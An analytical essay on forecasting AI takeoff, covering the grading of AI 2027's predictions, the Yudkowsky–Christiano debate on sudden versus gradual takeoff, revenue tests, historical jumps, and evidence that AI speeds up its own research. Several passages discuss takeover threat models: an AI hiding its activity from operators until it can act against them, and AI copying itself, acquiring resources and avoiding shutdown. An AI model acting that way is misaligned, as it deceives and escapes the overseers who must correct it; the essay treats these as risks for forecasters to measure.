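In July 2026, the AI Futures Project added a note to its February post saying that, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data, the pace was more like 75%. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged.

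Both grades are averages since April 2025, so they understate how much the pace must have changed. At 0.65, the world had covered about 5.9 months of the scenario by the end of 2025, and at 0.75, about 11.3 months by July 2026. If the two grades are comparable, the world covered 5.4 scenario months in the six months between them, a pace of 0.9. A forecaster who expects the recent pace to continue would use 0.9 for the rest of the path, which would bring the start of the takeoff forward from August to about June 2027.

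The February and August grades may not be comparable. For the August grade, the forecasters dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and they began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal AI systems. Retiring predictions whose dates have long passed is reasonable, but it also removed the miss on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the increase between February and August could come from the change in the list.

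The August update also converts the pace into a date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo treats this as a fourth method, alongside extrapolations of time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. He moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it. Such a small change seems about right, because the pace estimate depends so much on how the graders count.

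The largest error in August concerned public attention to AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. One commenter trusted the survey more, arguing that the forecasters' impressions come disproportionately from people who already react to AI news. The forecasters agreed that outsiders with no other information should trust the survey too. They also relayed a more basic objection, that the pace of AI progress doesn't depend on whether the public notices. Public attention is a fair test of the scenario as a whole, but it probably shouldn't affect an estimate of when the takeoff will begin.

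### Vague predictions and easy ones

The pace multiplier leaves out most of the scenario, because most of it is prose. The graders went through the text for 2025 almost sentence by sentence and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They counted the passage about AI assistants that order burritos as correct, since OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used such agents. The scenario clearly missed on the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months and the graders thought was really zero to two.

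Other judgments were less clear. The scenario described coding agents that take instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams. The graders did not find that either was used especially heavily, but they judged the prediction right in spirit because agents were working more independently. They judged the prediction about AI help with biological weapons to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. The companies did this partly as a precaution, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement of what a terrorist could do with the models.

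A reader disputed the grade for another passage, in which the writers had said that companies would update their models "frequently". The graders counted this as true because companies were releasing new versions more often and several OpenAI models were probably continuations of the same one. The reader took the word to mean something closer to daily or weekly retraining and would have given the passage a B or B-minus. The graders' reading is better, since the scenario doesn't include continual retraining of that kind until early 2027. The writers could have avoided this dispute by giving a number of updates per year.

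Even predictions that seem precise can be hard to grade. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a flurry of news about AI proving theorems, the author decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection found it more ambiguous.

Easy predictions cause the opposite problem. Nobody disputes their grades, but readers learn very little from them. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would train its model to follow a written document of goals and rules. This was already true at publication, and its writers admit in the grading that it "was an easy one". Such predictions aren't counted in the 0.65, but they make the claim that most qualitative predictions are on pace sound more impressive than it is.

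Comparing the scenario with what other people predicted is a better way to find the informative items. In a survey the graders cite about AI progress in 2025, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Since people with very different views of takeoff made much the same mistake, the scenario's miss on that benchmark is only weak evidence against its view of takeoff in particular. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while *AI 2027* came close on the revenue of the largest one, so that success is harder to dismiss as something everyone expected.

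*AI 2027*'s pace below 1 means it was too fast on average, but a forecaster who was too slow could easily have been further from the truth. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

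### Who does the grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and had an obvious interest in a good result. Their main safeguard is a public spreadsheet that lists every numerical prediction and how they resolved it. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts, relies on the same safeguard. It never edits a prediction's wording after publication and prints a justification with every verdict, so readers can check whether the grading was generous. Its 2026 edition counted 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses among ten forecasts from the year before. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

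The February grading of the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* shows little sign of leniency. The graders averaged by category, which gave a lower total than weighting every prediction equally, although their headline figure of 0.65 is near the top of the range this method produced. They also used the lower scores on SWE-bench Verified and judged uplift against an original estimate they no longer believed. They were more generous with the prose claims, often judging that a claim "seems fairly accurate".

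An outsider who works on AI adoption in Hamburg has kept a separate record, splitting the scenario into 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. So 27 of the 53, or 51%, were at least on track. Leaving out the nine that were not yet testable raises the share to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%. None of these percentages measures how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. A prediction that comes true two months late lowers the share, as does one that never comes true, but only the second is a reason to doubt the scenario's direction.

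The keeper of this record also noticed that the scenario's risks were arriving earlier than its capabilities. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own, about a year before the scenario places this, in early 2027. Benchmark scores, meanwhile, were behind the scenario's schedule. Planners who rely on benchmarks for warning could therefore get it too late. However, the pattern depends partly on how the predictions are sorted, since finding security flaws is itself a capability.

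A second scenario-like forecast to go through this process is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It predicted AGI by 2027 and an arms race between the United States and China. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) reports a check of the essay's claims in March 2026. The evaluator used Anthropic's Claude to do the analysis and Google's Gemini to look for faults in it. Infrastructure investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the essay's predictions, benchmark results broadly matched them, and the government's response was behind.

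The grade for revenue shows why graders should measure lateness in time. Aschenbrenner predicted annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion, a shortfall of 40%. The August update from the AI Futures Project assumes that Anthropic's revenue is growing fivefold to sevenfold a year. At fivefold growth, $60 billion becomes $100 billion in under four months, which would make the prediction about right. One commenter thought the evaluator's low rating was harsh, since the figure was within a factor of two and it wasn't yet April, and the evaluator changed the wording.

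Another commenter complained that the evaluation had neglected the essay's most important claim, the arms race, and saw no evidence of one. The evaluator then added a section on it, finding that competition with China had intensified as Aschenbrenner predicted, but that he had failed to foresee how well China would innovate independently and how well openly available models would do.

A later scorecard for the same essay, from mid-2026, covers eight predictions. It rates three as on track, one as wrong and two as open. The other two, an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 and superintelligence after it, are too early to grade. The prediction rated wrong is that openly available models would fade. A commenter disputed that rating, arguing that those models were still far behind the best private ones. The scorecard's maker had said in advance that the verdict would change if the gap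 exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Setting such conditions beforehand makes it harder to change the standard later, and the graders of *AI 2027* could do the same.

### What the early predictions test

The gradable parts of *AI 2027* also come almost entirely from before its takeoff. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and the speed-up becomes extreme only during 2027. Without this feedback loop, the scenario's figures for revenue, data centres and benchmark scores in 2025 would have been almost the same. Good grades for 2025 therefore support its account of how AI approaches the takeoff, but give almost no information about whether progress then accelerates enough to produce superintelligence within a year.

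Even the date of the takeoff is less closely tied to benchmarks than it seems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect fast benchmark progress and still expect advanced AI to arrive late, because she thinks benchmarks measure it poorly. In her view, a scenario could predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about the date by many years.

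The overall pace also makes a scenario hard to refute. The graders apply it only if events are "roughly on track", but don't say how far events can stray before it stops applying. At a pace of 0.3, the same division would only delay the start of the takeoff to early 2031. The average can also hide a missing mechanism. If revenue and benchmark scores rose on schedule while AI's contribution to research stayed flat, the average might still be 0.7 or 0.8, even though the feedback loop the scenario depends on had not started.

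The predictions for the end of 2026 are somewhat more informative, and the graders listed several to watch: annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company, and a 1.9-fold speed-up of software research. They also give two figures for the time horizon at an 80% success rate. At the scenario's speed, a central trajectory from the old model reaches about three working weeks, while a trajectory built by hand in the newer model reaches about a year. A result of two months would be far ahead of the first and far behind the second, so this prediction won't be much of a test unless the group says which figure counts.

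Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. Of the quantities they track, AI's contribution to its own development comes closest to testing the scenario's mechanism. It was behind schedule in February, but by November Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. Nobody could have predicted that reversal from an overall pace of 0.65 or 0.75.

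## Which observations separate a sudden takeoff from a gradual one?

*AI 2027*'s early grades hardly test its takeoff forecast, so forecasters need observations that would distinguish between rival accounts of takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, expects a sudden takeoff, and Paul Christiano expects a gradual one. They have looked for such observations together and found surprisingly few.

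### The two hypotheses

In 2018, Christiano defined a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects a gradual takeoff because people usually build a mediocre version of a technology before an excellent one, so AI that makes the economy grow by 50% a year should arrive some years before AI that makes it grow by 100%. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he writes that most of the disagreement is about the period before anyone builds powerful AI. He thinks weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then.

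Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this definition in writing. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He gave several reasons why earlier AI systems would affect the economy so little. One was that regulators and institutions adopt new technology slowly, so an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval still takes months. Another was that some abilities matter only once they are nearly complete. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave well, while one that could hide everything could act against them. The difference in ability might be small, and the operators would see nothing unusual until the end.

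Yudkowsky's main historical example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as humans but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the planet. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas engineers try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that the example still shows that a small change in design can produce a far more general mind. He is right that this is possible, but one case from a process so unlike engineering is weak evidence of how likely it is.

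### Why world output is a poor test

Christiano's definition is precise, but world output will distinguish the two kinds of takeoff only very late. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Suppose the first one-year doubling starts in January 2030 and the economy grows by 3% in 2026. For the takeoff to count as gradual, growth would have to average about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 to complete a four-year doubling in time. Anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy by 2030 is therefore almost committed to predicting a sudden takeoff in Christiano's sense, even if AI improves smoothly throughout. AI hasn't yet visibly changed world growth, which is consistent with both a gradual takeoff that starts later and a sudden one that starts soon.

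*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a related objection. AI could improve steadily for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, then overtake everything else within a year or two. A commenter on the same post replied with an example in which AI can do any work that people do and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. But it had already more than doubled over the previous four years, as AI grew from almost nothing to match human output, which was also growing, so the takeoff is still gradual.

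The answer changes if AI output grows much faster than threefold a year. At tenfold growth, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. AI would have added about 12% to the economy in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as sudden. The AI Futures Project's August update assumed that Anthropic's revenue was growing fivefold to sevenfold a year. If all AI output kept growing at that rate, Christiano would be wrong by his own definition, even though AI revenue would have grown smoothly.

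History provides little evidence on this question. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for times when the world economy doubled quickly without first completing a slower doubling. The best candidate is the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, when output had probably not doubled in the preceding 24,000 years, but records from that period are very sparse. A faster doubling after 1300 doesn't strictly count, because output had already doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200.

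World output could also rise too late to serve as a warning. Building factories and replacing old businesses takes years, while a political or military takeover could take less time. The point of no return might come while growth statistics still look ordinary.

### The revenue test

In 2023, Christiano suggested a test that could give partial results much earlier. On the gradual view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the sudden view they earn less, but people who hold it rarely say how much less, so Christiano guessed for them. He spread the probability for annual AI revenue at the start of the takeoff evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10 million and $10 trillion. Each of the six tenfold steps in that range therefore has a one-in-six chance of containing the actual figure.

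If revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps are over. Someone with the sudden view would have given this a chance of two thirds, and someone with the gradual view would have thought it practically certain. The likelihood ratio is 3 to 2 in favour of the gradual view. At $100 billion, four steps are over, the sudden view gave only a one-third chance of getting this far, and the ratio is 3 to 1. For revenue of R dollars a year, it is

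likelihood ratio = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

Christiano guessed in 2023 that such systems would earn about $1 billion that year. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported in late September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. The two companies' combined total is about $135 billion, excluding all other companies. The next table starts from even odds. It also shows a more generous version of the sudden view, with a ceiling of $100 trillion, that Christiano was willing to accept.

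| Annual revenue passed without a takeoff | Ratio for the gradual view, $10 trillion ceiling | Probability of the gradual view | Ratio, $100 trillion ceiling | Probability of the gradual view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 60% | 1.4 | 58% |
| $100 billion | 3.0 | 75% | 2.3 | 70% |
| $135 billion | 3.2 | 76% | 2.4 | 71% |
| $1 trillion | 6.0 | 86% | 3.5 | 78% |

Both revenue figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They are also annualised, meaning scaled up from a recent period to a full year. But the test leaves room for large errors. If the true total were half as large, the ratio would still be about 2.8.

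A more serious problem is that revenue can differ from impact. A company may pay for AI tools that don't improve its output, and a scientist may get far more from a subscription than she pays. Christiano noted that revenue also depends on unimportant accounting details, such as whether a firm sells a service to another or uses it internally, and thought cost might be a more reliable measure.

A reader who already moved towards the gradual view when revenue passed $1 billion should now apply only the remaining factor of about 2.1, because the table's full factor of 3.2 would count the $1 billion milestone twice. The table's percentages also assume that one of the two views is true, so they leave out the possibility that AI stops improving and no takeoff happens.

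Until a takeoff begins, the test can also favour only the gradual view, because each year of growing revenue without a takeoff supports that view and only a sudden takeoff would support the other. Christiano acknowledged this and thought it unavoidable. If one person says that a bus will come at noon and another says it could come at any time between eleven and noon, each minute of waiting favours the first person. This is reasonable, but it means that a steadily rising probability for the gradual view doesn't show that the danger of a sudden takeoff next year has gone away.

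### Does the sudden view make any prediction about revenue?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, objected that Christiano had attributed to his opponents a prediction they never made, then judged it wrong. Byrnes's version of the hypothesis is about a kind of algorithm that doesn't exist yet. He thinks today's large language models mostly recombine ideas from their training data, and that a future system will be able to invent new concepts, notice its own mistakes and keep learning reliably. Once researchers widely know how to build such a system, he thinks superintelligence could plausibly follow within a couple of years. He considers how much money language models earn in the meantime a separate question about software markets.

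He also argued that nobody should have been surprised by the first billion dollars. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth about $60 billion a year, and computers had been producing poor but useful translations since the 1990s. Christiano's lower limit of $10 million was therefore too low. Raising it to $10 billion leaves three tenfold steps instead of six. Revenue of $135 billion then gives a ratio of 1.6, and the probability of the gradual view falls from 76% to 62%.

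Christiano answered that a belief in sudden takeoff must rule out something. If ordinary AI systems transform the economy before Byrnes's new algorithm arrives, the takeoff isn't sudden in the sense they were debating. Byrnes suggested that ordinary AI might level off once it was about as important as the internet or the car, which would be an enormous change by everyday standards but smaller than the one the new algorithm would bring. Christiano accepted this as a possible view but asked how likely Byrnes thought each level was. If Byrnes put all his probability on a plateau between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, nothing that has happened so far would count against him. But Christiano saw no reason in principle why ordinary AI could have an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. Byrnes said he would have to think more about where he expected the plateau.

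Byrnes is right that the ratio of 3.2 depends on a distribution that no defender of the sudden view has endorsed. A distribution supplied by the defenders themselves would be much better. If Byrnes gave a probability that ordinary AI earns more than $1 trillion a year before his new algorithm appears, the next tenfold rise in revenue would properly test his view. Without that probability, the ratio for his version of the sudden view is probably close to 1, and it is higher for anyone who expected AI to have little economic effect before the end.

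Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, takes roughly this position. In a reply to Byrnes, he wrote that the most extreme version of the sudden view is not "already falsified", but that people have gained some evidence against it. The gradual view predicted the enormous investment in AI that has since occurred, while the sudden view predicted almost nothing either way. He judged this evidence to favor the gradual view by about 2 to 1, which would lower a confident believer in the sudden view only from 90% to 82%. Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with very little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

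Greenblatt's own forecast lies between the extremes. He thinks takeoff will probably last from six months to a few years, which he calls relatively slow. He also gives perhaps a 10% chance to a single leap in capability, worth at least two years of normal progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. A nine-month takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* falls within his gradual range, so evidence against Yudkowsky's extreme version should do little to reassure a planner who needs more than nine months to respond.

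### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In their 2021 exchanges, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet that would resolve within a few years. Yudkowsky named several things he thought more likely if Christiano was right than if he was, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and $10 trillion being spent to train a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect either. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and that could prove him badly wrong, but found none that would resolve in time.

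They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16%. If it happened, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favor, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If it didn't, Christiano would gain much less, a ratio of 92/84, or about 1.1.

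Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, recorded that an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems in July 2025, the last of the four years. According to OpenAI, the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. There was some doubt about the terms, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest, as Christiano explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market still resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's confirmation.

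Christiano had said in advance that he would respond by raising his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. He reasoned that a win would suggest that AI progress depends heavily on when people put effort into a problem, and less on slow, smooth improvement from larger models. An ability that nobody had worked on could then appear quite suddenly once someone tried.

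He also acknowledged that the bet mostly tested a hunch about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated mathematics, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and the result says little about progress in areas where many companies compete. One commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight as a forecaster because of the bet would be far too much, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. The lower number is more accurate for judging their theories of takeoff, since both men had thought about the bet's question only briefly.

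The way the AI won also weakens the case for the larger update. OpenAI attributed the result to general methods, not ones built for mathematics. An AI had reached the silver-medal standard the year before, so the gold looks more like the next step in a rapid advance than a sudden jump. Even if a reader accepts Christiano's full factor of 7 to 3 and weighs it against the revenue ratio of 3.2, the gradual view keeps an advantage of about 1.4 to 1, which gives it a probability of 58% for someone who started at even odds. With the commenter's factor of 1.05 instead, the probability is about 75%. The Olympiad result could cancel much of the revenue evidence, but only for someone who considers it a far better test of takeoff than Christiano's own caveats suggest.

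When Yudkowsky raised economic growth again in the comments, Christiano offered terms for a bet that would test takeoff more directly. Yudkowsky would win, for example, if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. A planner would learn a great deal from such a result, but probably too late to act on it.

### How often do technologies jump?

Other technologies can provide a base rate for sudden progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 3 units a year and a new machine added 300 at once, the jump was about a hundred years. It classed a jump of at least a hundred years as large, and as robust if it also clearly broke with the earlier trend.

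"Discontinuous progress in history: an update" examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives, and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them, or 32%. That share is at best an upper bound for trends in general, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Ten events caused all 14 of the large jumps. The performance of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate, and neither did the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that started the current AI boom, appeared in 2012.

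The base rate of sudden jumps depends heavily on whether one counts by year or by data point. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which suggests a 0.1% chance that a given trend will have one next year. But 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. At that rate, an AI benchmark that gets twelve new records a year would have about a 16% chance of at least one jump.

Measuring jumps in years of ordinary progress also works badly for a technology that already moves fast. METR found that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, ten years of progress would be about 17 doublings, an increase of more than 100,000-fold. An AI system could make a very dangerous leap equal to two years of ordinary progress, and it would not qualify as even a moderate jump in the study.

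The individual cases are more informative than the average. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events, which include the first atomic bombs, two transatlantic telegraph cables and the Pyramid of Djoser. Several of them look much less sudden on closer inspection:

| Event | The jump | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| First non-stop flight across the Atlantic, 1919 | About four times the speed of the fastest liners | Aircraft had been improving for years but lacked the range to cross |
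| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | A missile without power for most of its flight must be extremely fast to go that far |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Thousands of times the power of TNT for its weight | New physics, a minimum amount of material for a chain reaction, and huge spending |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | An engineer's ambition, with too little demand to fill it |

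Aircraft crossing the Atlantic are the closest parallel to Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds. Their range and speed improved fairly steadily, but they did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole distance. An observer tracking aircraft range could have seen this coming, even though the crossing record gave no warning. Grace makes the same point about missiles. For AI, this suggests watching the abilities that a takeover would require, such as hiding activity from operators, rather than relying on revenue to reveal them.

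A large jump on one measure can have little effect on the world. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, but it ran at a loss and ended up laying telegraph cable. The size of the jump also depends on which curve one draws. Navy ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if one extends that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 or 13 years ahead. People who plot AI progress face the same choice, because a point well above a straight line may lie on a curve that was already bending upwards.

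### Which questions would change people's minds?

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for their disagreements informally. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to do so systematically, though it studied catastrophe by 2100 rather than the speed of takeoff. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which 22 people, half worried and half sceptical, worked together to find out why they disagreed so strongly. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

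The participants searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the groups. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. The subtitle of the journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), mentions the limits of adversarial collaboration.

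Percentage points can hide large changes in small probabilities. A sceptic who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would rise to about 1.2%, a tenfold increase that closes only a twentieth of the gap. To reach 20%, she would need a combined ratio of about 208. Five independent observations as strong as the revenue test's 3 to 1 would be enough, but these are hard to find. They would also have to bear on catastrophe itself, which revenue hardly does.

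For McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Conditional Trees*, the institute also interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters one at a time, and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views of AI risk. The researchers then estimated how informative each question was, meaning how far its answer would move a forecast on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20%, and a question has a 10% chance of a "yes" that would raise her estimate to 29% and a 90% chance of a "no" that would lower it to 19%. On average, the answer would move her estimate by 1.8 percentage points.

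The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, by this kind of measure, the interview questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The comparison relies on the judgments of only eight superforecasters, so the factor of nine is very uncertain. It still suggests that the most popular questions are a poor guide to what forecasters should measure.

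Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the four most informative near-term indicators to the public, along with the question of whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. One of the study's indicators was whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years from 2023 to 2030. Traders on a separate prediction market gave that collapse in population about an 8% chance if revenue did double at that rate and 4% if it didn't. So these traders thought the catastrophe was more likely under the same revenue growth that Christiano counts as evidence against a sudden takeoff. The two views are compatible, because rapid growth makes powerful AI more likely to arrive this century but can also make its arrival less surprising.

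The worried experts and the sceptics also disagree partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. Evidence that AI is moving faster than they assumed could matter more to these sceptics than another argument about whether it is dangerous.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and causes, but rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, agreed about the present state of the technology but disagreed about how fast it would advance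 and whether people could recover from its failures. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, but the pattern helps explain why new benchmark records and revenue figures change so few minds. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up its own development bear more directly on how fast it will advance.

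## Is AI speeding up its own development as fast-onset scenarios require?

Companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of AI. A scenario like *AI 2027* also requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner, despite being harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

A standard way to write this feedback loop, borrowed from the economics of growth, is

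g = c × R^λ / A^β, with R = k × A^θ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and g is the rate at which A grows. R is total research effort, from people and AI together, and c and k are constants. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly discoveries get harder, and θ measures how strongly improvements in AI increase research effort. θ is 0 if AI is useless for research and 1 if AI does all of it, because software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

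Putting the expression for R into the equation for g makes g proportional to A^(λθ − β). Progress therefore keeps accelerating on its own only if

λ × θ > β

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, θ has to be above two thirds for the acceleration to sustain itself. If θ is one half, AI could still help researchers a great deal, but the boost would fade unless the company kept adding people and chips. In a discussion of the loop's economics in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham also ask whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

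A loop that meets the condition may still be much too slow for *AI 2027*. Suppose A first doubles in six months. If λθ exceeds β by 0.1, each later doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and the model reaches runaway growth in about seven and a half years. If λθ exceeds β by 0.5, it reaches runaway growth in less than 21 months.

### Would a shortage of chips break the loop?

AI can supply a company with far more thinking, but researchers also need chips to run experiments. The dispute is about how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. The next table shows how research output changes if thinking rises from 1 to 100 while chips stay at 1.

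| How research combines thinking (L) and chips (K) | Formula | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking replaces chips fairly well | √(L × K) | 10 times |
| Thinking replaces chips poorly | 2 / (1/L + 1/K) | About 2 times |
| Every idea needs a fixed amount of chips | The smaller of L and K | No change |

With the middle formula, even unlimited thinking could at most double research output, so θ would fall towards zero and the loop would stop. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that good researchers get much more out of the same chips by testing ideas on small models, abandoning failing experiments early and writing code that wastes less computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding 100 times faster would speed up algorithmic progress about 5 times, which falls between the top two rows.

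Training time also slows AI progress, because a better algorithm doesn't improve a company's AI until the company has trained a model with it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead added this delay to their forecasting model in August 2026, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they say it reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff.

### What programmers reported, and what a trial found

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The trial tested early-2025 tools on large, familiar projects, so it isn't a good estimate of AI's value inside an AI company. But it shows that people can be wrong about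 whether AI is speeding them up, which is a problem for most of the later evidence.

In a follow-up with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, METR (2026) found that the new programmers finished tasks about 4% sooner with AI (interval from 15% sooner to 9% later). METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. Programmers who rely on AI every day are reluctant to join an experiment that bars them from using it on half the tasks.

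Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers reported working about 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be right if people use AI partly for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart that few colleagues read.

Anthropic's own figures were higher. The Decoder reported that its developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, and that 130 employees surveyed in March gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with the model Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought both figures overstated the gain in productivity. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees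 4x more productive* asked what question employees had been given in the March survey and how long they had spent on it.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that even the code figure implies a substantial gain. He found that every standard economic model he tried gives an uplift above 2 for Anthropic's researchers if the new code is as good and concise as the old. In one simple version, if coding accounts for a third of research and the other two thirds don't change, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the research. If coding accounts for a fifth, the gain is only about 1.5 times. His colleagues disagreed with some of this, and the assumption of equal quality is doubtful, since Anthropic rated Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

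### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is a more direct test of whether AI is speeding up its own development than any survey of programmers. METR staff interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees and had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code volume and staff surveys.

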